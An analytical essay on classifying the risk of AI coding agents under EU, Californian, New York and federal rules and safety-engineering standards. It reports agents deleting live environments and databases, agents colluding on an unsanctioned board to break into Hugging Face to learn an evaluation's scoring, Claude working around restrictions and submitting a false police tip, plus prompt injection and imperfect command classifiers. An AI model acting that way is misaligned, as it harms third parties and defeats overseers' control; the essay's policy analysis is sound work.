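In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers let Kiro make some changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief and blames user error, "not AI", saying someone had misconfigured the role that set the tool's permissions. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. It also denies a second outage that the newspaper reported.

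The two accounts disagree about whether the main mistake was the agent's decision or the engineer's setup, but in either case a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the interruption. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, which is a good reason to include human accounts and ordinary scripts in the inventory too. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

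The EU's test would probably not have flagged this case either. Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend, which is not a listed use. Cloud computing can count as critical infrastructure, but the Commission's draft also requires that the system protect that infrastructure from physical harm, and an agent that changes a billing tool does not.

### A deleted course website and harm that is harder to trace

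*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the site's network, services and database, which held years of course data. Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS support.

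Grigorev later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much. By letting it both prepare and carry out the changes, he had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. The agent had enough access to destroy the live system without separate approval. Annex III covers education, but its listed uses include decisions such as admission and grading, not the upkeep of a course website, so a use-based tier would also have missed this risk.

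In all three cases, the damage happened while the agent was working, which made the cause relatively easy to find. Harm from merged code is harder to trace and probably appears less often in news reports. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down his company's production database if someone hadn't caught the problem before release. A similar fault that got through might have looked like an ordinary outage.

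Even a company's own accounts of an outage may differ on the cause. Nolan reports that an internal Amazon document about a series of incidents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The electricity company could make such disputes easier to settle by recording, with every merged change, which installation wrote it and what that installation could reach at the time.

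## Classifying by what the model can do

A list of what an agent can access shows how much damage it could do, but not how likely that damage is, which depends partly on the model. A weak model may misread an instruction and delete a database, while a strong one may find a way around a control meant to stop it. Capability-based rules apply to the model wherever a customer installs it.

### The EU's test for systemic risk

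Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception.

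A developer can estimate the number before training starts. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results on practice tasks, adds to the total.

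The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its training data and its number of business users. Point (e) covers test results, autonomy and access to tools, so a model trained with little compute could be designated if it is very good at running commands. Designation is slower than counting operations because someone has to gather evidence about the model first. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and the AI Office has invited bids for help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

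### Thresholds in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, have the heaviest duties. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore have different duties if only one exceeds the revenue threshold.

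SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's designation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

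Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on advance notice, since test results are available only once there is a model to test, but less well on verification. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

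New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill the legislature passed that June would also have covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. This technique, known as distillation, is one way to get a capable model without much compute. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

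### Federal access before release

The US government's arrangements are less clear. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

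A vendor can't predict whether such a system will affect its agent. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. A customer whose coding agent ran on one of the withdrawn models would also have had to switch to another for nearly three weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

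### Thresholds that developers set by testing

Compute is only a proxy for capability, but some developers test for capability itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer's safety framework specifies in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical knowledge create and deploy biological weapons. The developer then tests its models. In one type of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model improves their success rate. The framework links the results to decisions about development and release.

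For coding agents, the thresholds that matter most concern cyberattacks and AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a model in its "High" cybersecurity category if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting the kind of vulnerabilities that real attackers use. The first model OpenAI put in this category, in February 2026, was a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. That is not surprising, because finding a bug takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

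Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when AI's help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents dated a day apart in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended prospectus, it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

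Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is going. But this makes the classification partly a forecast. Two careful assessors could disagree about it given the same test results, which they could hardly do about a count of operations.

### Rules that apply before anyone has chosen a use

Capability-based rules can take effect while a model is still in training. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition of a frontier developer, which includes a company that has only started training a model and intends to exceed the threshold. Nobody knows at that stage whether customers will use the model for web pages or breaker software. The model's developer only has to count the operations used in training, while the vendor of the electricity company's agent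 has to guess when it states the agent's intended purpose.

These rules also deal better with deliberate misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the AI Act contains relatively little about people who use agents maliciously, while the code of practice for general-purpose models sets out extensive measures against misuse. Classifying agents by intended purpose does little to address misuse, because vendors don't intend their agents to be used for crimes such as breaking into a bank.

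Capability-based tiers can also cover coding agents used inside AI companies, which may be more capable than any on sale. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so an unreleased agent usually has no use-based tier. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

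The EU's rules for models are weaker on this point. Recital 97 leaves out a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes the code for the company's next public model is arguably essential to a product, but the company could dispute that.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

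We can use two incidents from 2026 to ask which method would have raised an alarm. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that once-hypothetical risks from frontier AI are now documented, including models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. Both incidents involved agents that could act on other people's systems, though neither involved a customer's coding agent.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles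 Times reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Uuk reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent incidents, including their number and what the companies have changed since.

A use-based test would not have flagged these agents. They were being evaluated before release, and solving cybersecurity problems is not a use listed in Annex III.

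Classifying by capability would have worked better. A company that runs a cybersecurity evaluation already suspects that its model may be good at attacks, and OpenAI had put a coding model in its "High" category five months earlier. However, a threshold based on test results can't cover harm done before the results are in, and these agents did the damage during the kind of test meant to establish how dangerous they are. A compute threshold avoids this problem, because OpenAI knew before the evaluation began how much compute it had used.

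Even so, OpenAI would only have learned from the label to be careful with the model, not that the isolation was faulty or that hundreds of agents would cooperate. Capability thresholds normally apply to one model at a time, and an ability that looks manageable in one agent may be much more dangerous in 700. A record of the agents' access would also have missed the fault if someone had copied "isolated" from the design document instead of testing the isolation.

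### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

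In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune and The Business Times covered the incident.

This case is hard to classify by capability. In October 2025, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, part of its line of small, cheap models. The company applied a lower safety level to it than to its larger models of the time because tests had found only a limited risk of it helping someone make weapons. That finding may well have been correct, but a model needs only a web form and a live connection to send a false tip, not rare skill. A tier based on a model's most dangerous capabilities gives little warning of harm that almost any model could cause.

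Use-based classification would have missed it as well. Annex III covers law enforcement, but the uses it lists are police uses of AI, and Anthropic was testing a model. The warning sign was in the evaluation's setup, which was connected to the live internet. Anthropic responded by removing that connection, which would have helped as much with a weak model as with a strong one.

### When capable models need less compute

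Statutory thresholds rest on the assumption that the most capable models take the most compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This matters in California, where the law counts later stages of training as well as the first.

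To see what this means for each law, suppose the electricity company's vendor offers two versions of its agent. The standard version's model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and the budget version's took 5 × 10^24.

| Rule | Threshold | Standard agent's model | Budget agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Covered only if the Commission designates it |
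| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Federal access framework | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

The EU's threshold works fairly well, because a model just under 10^26 operations is still far above 10^25, although Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many Claude models come close to the lower number. The state thresholds work less well. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds 10^26, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks its largest ones may. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a smaller Claude model would not need one, even if it was among the best in the world at writing code.

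The problem is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations this year would need about 6.7 × 10^25 next year and 7.4 × 10^24 after three years. By then, a developer could match this year's model without reaching any of the thresholds in the table.

Lowering the thresholds creates a different problem. In October 2026, a draft bill from Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 operations was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His objection has merit because computing gets cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations each year. A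 fixed threshold can therefore miss some of the most capable models while covering a growing number of ordinary ones.

### Perplexity as a replacement for compute

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that does not depend on how efficiently a developer trains. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends comparing models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The calculation takes the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next, and averages over all N tokens:

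loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is ln(4), or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. If the model improves and the probability rises to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3.

Pachocki argues that most methods in AI development harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. A model that can predict the next line of an unfamiliar program has probably learned a good deal about what the program does. Kaplan summarises the proposal as common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

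Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting operations. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with a third of the compute, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right metric.

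Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. He also thought that the measure was easy to game and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

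Ivanov quantifies the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scores on a general capability index at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially since a cap would give developers a reason to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

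Perplexity leaves out the later training, which is a serious weakness when classifying coding agents. Much of what distinguishes an agent from a text predictor, such as running tests, reading the errors and trying again, comes from that training.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, raises the more practical objection that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text the developer tests. Measuring the loss per character would remove much of the token problem, and developers could agree on a shared set of test documents. Neither change would address O'Shei's other objection, that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential that gives a program access to a service).

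### One answer for all four repositories

Even a perfect measure of capability would put all of the electricity company's repositories in the same tier, because its agent uses the same model to edit the website (A), the applicant-ranking system (B), the breaker software (C) and the login library (D). But a mistake in A could put a wrong tariff on a web page, while a mistake in C could cause a blackout.

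The setting can also change how well a model performs. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The second version, which had better models and oversight tools, did substantially better in Anthropic's offices. But it did badly at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it ordered live fish, gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000. *Regulating AI Agents* warns more generally that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents in real settings.

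An agent with a weaker model can be more dangerous than one with a stronger model. Suppose the website team runs the vendor's standard agent on its isolated machine, while the library engineer runs the budget agent on a laptop that holds the password for the customer database. Under the EU's presumption, the website team has the riskier model. But the library engineer's agent can delete customer records and merge changes into code that the breaker software uses. It may also be more likely to do this by accident, because a weaker model misunderstands more instructions.

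The Replit deletion in July 2025 is a real case of this kind. Coding models were much weaker then than they are now, but the agent needed only access to a live database to erase it, not unusual ability. A stronger model might have followed the instruction to stop, so greater capability could have reduced the risk in this case.

Capability still matters in some situations. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page that the agent read, a strong model might find a vulnerability in the login library that a weak one would overlook. The company therefore has reason to find out how good its agent is at finding security holes. But this information is useful only if the company also knows what the agent can reach, because the same skill is harmless on a machine with no connection to anything valuable.

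### What Congress might classify

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and what the government can require.

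| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

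All three would classify models or their developers, not a customer's installation. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 set its tiers by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's own draft combined its compute threshold with a measure of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A long blackout might do that much harm, but deleting a customer database almost certainly would not. The government would have to judge the model without knowing which of the model's thousands of customers run a power grid.

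The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in covering coding agents inside AI companies, because the government would test models before both internal and external deployment. The government could also require developers to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim believes would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

The same draft has one rule that doesn't depend on classifying anything in advance. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent at the electricity company's American sister company sent customer records to strangers, the customers might have a claim against the model's developer, whatever the model's capability. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a faulty line of code that an engineer approved months earlier.

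The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028, more than six months after the EU's rules for Annex III uses.

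## Classifying by access, autonomy and the chance of catching errors

Use-based and capability-based rules both give the electricity company's agent a single tier, whichever repository it edits. The company has to classify each installation separately to get different tiers for the website and the breaker software. It can find most of the facts it needs in its list of what each installation can reach. Someone still has to decide which combinations of access and supervision are dangerous, and how much weight to give the chance that the company would notice a mistake.

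### Five levels of autonomy

One approach is to rate agents on a scale of how much they do without their users. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role. The right-hand column below applies them to the apostrophe bug on the login page.

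| Level | User's role | Who does what | The login bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The engineer finds the faulty line and asks for a correction |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The engineer writes the fix while the agent writes tests |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks whether hyphens should work too |
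| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action approved | The engineer approves the merge |
| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch the logs and press an emergency stop | The agent fixes, merges and deploys |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and which tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with access to many systems may ask for approval before every step. A vendor could therefore offer the same model at any of the five levels of autonomy.

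ARC adopts these levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. That is a reasonable starting point, but the levels don't separate the electricity company's two installations, even though the library engineer's agent could do far more harm than the website team's. The website team's agent runs commands freely and needs an engineer to approve the merge, which is level 4. The library engineer's agent merges its own changes and involves the engineer only when it gets stuck, which is also closest to level 4.

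The levels also leave out some useful supervision. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the request, so on a strict reading, a review by a second engineer doesn't lower the level. But the second engineer may be more likely than the user to spot a mistake, because they had no part in the request.

Another difficulty with Level 4 is that the agent has to know which actions are consequential enough to need approval, a problem Feng and colleagues leave open. When the agent removed the program version from the logs in repository D, the edit looked like routine tidying, so a Level 4 agent might well have made it without asking.

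### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) ignores the user's role at first and counts kinds of access. It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Until developers can reliably detect such attacks, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

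- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

An attacker normally needs three things to do serious harm through hidden instructions: a way to get them to the agent, something valuable the agent can reach and a way for the agent to act on it. If a task requires an agent that allows all three, Meta says the agent must have supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

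Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, includes the rule in its guidance on agents as a minimum requirement for organisations. It interprets the third property broadly, so even an agent that only rewrites its own long-term memory counts as taking an automatic action.

The rule separates the company's two installations. The library engineer's agent can read the whole internet, use a password for the customer database and change the pipeline's settings, so it has all three properties. The website team's agent can change code, and some of its downloads may be untrustworthy, but it has no sensitive data, so it has at most two.

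It is less clear whether the library engineer's agent already has enough supervision. A classifier screens most of its actions, but the one Anthropic tested missed about 11% of dangerous commands, which is hard to call reliable. Deleting the database password from the laptop would not solve the problem, because the deployment pipeline is itself a sensitive system.

Suppose the team that maintains the breaker software has a third installation, an agent that can change repository C and merge its changes once the tests pass. It has no internet connection and reads only documents written by the company's own engineers. It closely resembles one of Meta's examples, the "High-Velocity Internal Coder", which changes production systems with little human intervention but receives only filtered data.

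The grid team's agent therefore satisfies the rule, although it could still black out a district by leaving out a minus sign. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A company that used the rule as its only test would be fairly well protected against attackers but might assign its most dangerous installation to the lowest tier.

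### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's guidance covers mistakes as well as attacks. The minister for digital development announced it at the World Economic Forum on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published a later version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

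The framework separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how to act. A software engineering agent that can search every file but change none has some autonomy and a small action-space. One that can browse the web and edit files, but only with approval at each step, has a larger action-space and less autonomy.

IMDA then lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood. Access to external systems is on both lists, because an agent can leak data through a connection and an attacker can get in through it. The factors would apply to the grid team's installation as follows.

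| Factor | Grid team's installation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Tolerance for error | An error can cause a blackout | Higher |
| Access to sensitive data | No customer data | Lower |
| Access to external systems | None | Lower |
| Scope of actions | Can change and merge code | Higher |
| Reversibility | The company can restore code but can't undo a blackout | Higher |
| **Likelihood** | | |
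| Autonomy | Merges without approval | Higher |
| Task complexity | Timing across several breakers | Higher |
| Exposure to external systems | None | Lower |
| Outside provider | The vendor knows more about the agent than the company does | Higher |
| System complexity | One agent working alone | Lower |

The list has no weights. If the company counted the answers, this installation would be near the middle of the scale, because the lack of customer data and outside connections would offset the danger of a blackout. It would make more sense to start with the worst credible harm and use the likelihood factors to adjust the tier.

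The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore-based automation firm that set its own tiers for an agent handling its internal IT requests. The firm scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The remaining 10% include production deployments and permission changes, which the agent doesn't handle.

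Under Dayos's rules, the library engineer's agent could not deploy its changes to the website overnight. But Dayos also puts access requests in its lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access from the wrong person, but can't recover what that person copied in the meantime. The electricity company would need to judge reversibility by whether an action's consequences can be undone, rather than whether a setting can be changed back.

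### Classifying each action

Even a well-chosen tier for the grid team's installation would treat all its work alike. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment and changing the current at which a breaker opens are both edits to C. Nannini and colleagues suggest setting the oversight separately for each action, using a hierarchy of four levels. For the breaker change, these might be:

1. Domain: operating the electricity grid
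2. Process: maintaining the breaker software
3. Decision type: changing a safety limit
4. Action instance: raising the limit for one breaker from 400 to 450 amperes this afternoon

Each level inherits the legal duties, risks and responsible people recorded for the level above, unless someone has set an exception. When the agent proposes an action, the system looks up the action's place in the hierarchy and adds current information, such as the model's confidence, whether its behaviour has drifted and whom the action affects. The same type of decision can therefore require an engineer's approval one day and only a log entry another. Nannini and colleagues connect this to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight to match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use.

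Sorting actions into categories would help the company spend its limited review time on the few changes that matter. However, the system has to categorize each action correctly, and the agent's description may not be enough for that. A request to "run the test script" sounds harmless, but the script may also deploy the code. If a second language model sorts the actions, the company also has to assess the risk of that model making errors.

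The shared library is harder to fit into a hierarchy, which works best when each action belongs to one domain. A change to D affects the website, the applicant ranking and the breakers. If the edit that shortened the logs were filed under "IT maintenance", it would inherit none of B's legal duties on record-keeping. The company would have to connect each decision type in D to every program that uses the library, and update those connections whenever another program adopts it.

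### Agents that coordinate other agents

Companies often divide a large task among several agents. A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, splits up the work, chooses an agent for each part, passes information between the agents and collects the results. It may also decide when another agent should check the work and when to stop for human approval.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should shift towards the layer that coordinates agents. Because a coordinator supervises a whole fleet, they reason, it is far more able to spread a risk through a network than any single agent.

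Suppose the electricity company wants a new login method in all its programs. The coordinator assigns one agent to the website, another to the breaker software and a third to the shared library. Each agent can write to only one repository, so each looks fairly contained. If the coordinator misunderstands the request, it can send the same wrong instruction to all three, even though it can't write to any repository itself and might look harmless on the company's list. The company should therefore classify the coordinator by the combined reach of the agents it directs.

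Hacker and Holweg also consider whether the AI Act needs a new category for widely used "base agents", with duties similar to those for general-purpose models. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. It could do enormous damage, yet fits none of the Act's high-risk categories. If it ran on a small model, it might also escape the duties for models with systemic risk. Regulating such an agent once, at its source, would be cheaper than asking every customer to assess it.

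Against this, they point out that much of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider may already have duties, and that another set of rules would burden the many small firms that build agents. They also expect the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and liability law to cover part of the risk, although the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to the company's own breaker software. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, though the case for it may become stronger as agents depend less on any one model. Their abstract sounds more radical, calling for a "fundamental shift" in oversight.

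### How safety engineers classify software tools

The methods so far do little to assess whether anyone would catch a mistake in the agent's code. Engineers who build cars, industrial plants and aircraft have long had to consider this for their software tools. An error in a compiler can put a fault in a car's brakes, even though the compiler is not part of the finished car. A faulty testing tool can fail to detect such a fault.

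ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, classifies tools in two steps. The first is to rate the tool's impact. A tool is rated TI1 if there is a good argument that a malfunction of the tool can't introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise.

In the second step, error detection, the company rates its confidence that its process would prevent or catch the tool's error. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything less gives TD3. The results of the two steps determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

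| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: no safety impact** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: possible safety impact** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is slightly misleading, because a higher level means that the company needs more confidence in the tool, not that it has more. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification, the process of showing that a tool is fit for its use, but tools at TCL1 don't. The severity of a possible accident doesn't change the TCL, but it affects which qualification methods the standard recommends.

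The classification depends mainly on how a company uses the tool. The same compiler can be TCL1 for a team that tests its output thoroughly and TCL3 for a team that doesn't.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, is closer to the electricity company's business. It puts tools that engineers use during development in three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the running program. A text editor is the usual example.
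- T2 tools test or check the program, so they can miss a fault but can't create one.
- T3 tools produce output that contributes to the running program, directly or indirectly. A compiler is one.

A coding agent that edits C would be T3, and it also does T2 work when it runs tests or reviews code. This classification is a problem for the argument that the law can treat an agent as just another programming tool, like a text editor or a compiler, because safety engineers put even those two in different classes. Unlike a TCL, the T class doesn't improve when the company has good tests. The standard considers separately how much the company relies on the tool and how the tool could fail.

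Aviation uses DO-330 together with DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification has five levels, and TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool that writes code for the most critical software needs TQL-1. A tool that could miss an error in that software but not introduce one needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also relies on it to skip other work.

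| Standard | Classes | Effect of good error detection | Effect of the severity of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 to TCL3 | Lowers the class | Changes the recommended qualification methods |
| IEC 61508 | T1 to T3 | None on the class | None on the class |
| DO-330 | TQL-1 to TQL-5 | No qualification if someone verifies the output | Raises the level |

### Applying the ISO method to the electricity company

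The company can use ISO 26262's two steps, although the standard is about cars and has no legal force over a substation. The website team's agent gets TI1, and therefore TCL1, because nothing it writes can affect a breaker. That classification would change if the website started publishing safety information, such as the location of fallen power lines.

The grid team's agent gets TI2, because a wrong line of C code can keep a breaker closed during a fault. Its confidence level then depends on the tests. The company could run every change on a simulated substation, using several hundred electrical faults chosen by engineers who have not seen the agent's code. The agent would be unable to edit these tests, and a change that failed one could not go live. If the tests reliably caught errors, the company could justify TD1, which gives TCL1.

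Suppose instead that the agent writes its own tests and an engineer approves each change after glancing at the summary. The agent and repository are the same, but the company has little reason to expect anyone to catch an error, so the classification is TD3, which gives TCL3. If the simulation covered common faults but not unusual combinations, TD2 and TCL2 might be appropriate.

The standard doesn't set a percentage for high confidence, so the company would have to choose one. If the agent makes 20 changes to C each working day and one in 20 contains a fault that could affect a breaker, it introduces one dangerous fault per day. Tests that catch 99% of these faults would miss about one every 100 working days, while tests that catch half would miss one every two working days.

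A second check can help a great deal, but only if it misses different faults from the first. If the tests miss 10% of faults and a reviewer independently misses 10%, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both miss the same faults, they still miss 10%. This can easily happen when an agent misreads a requirement and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading. In Anthropic's approval experiment, people rarely blocked the commands that the classifier had missed, which is some evidence of such overlap.

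C uses the shared library, D, so a change to D can affect the breakers even though D contains no breaker code. The change therefore gets TI2 and must meet the same demands as C. D's own tests check whether people can log in and whether the logs are complete, which is not enough to show that the breakers still work. The company would have to run the substation tests on C with the new version of the library.

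Even those tests might not justify TD1 for D. Tests on a simulated substation work well for finding a breaker that opens too late but poorly for finding a login page that lets in unauthorized users. The library could therefore get a higher confidence level than the breaker software unless the company adds security tests by people who know how attackers work.

| Repository | Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level |
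|---|---|---|---|
| A: public website | TI1 | Makes no difference | TCL1 |
| C: breaker control, with reliable independent tests | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| C: breaker control, where review is a formality | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| D: shared library, with substation tests but no independent security tests | TI2 | TD2 or TD3 | TCL2 or TCL3 |

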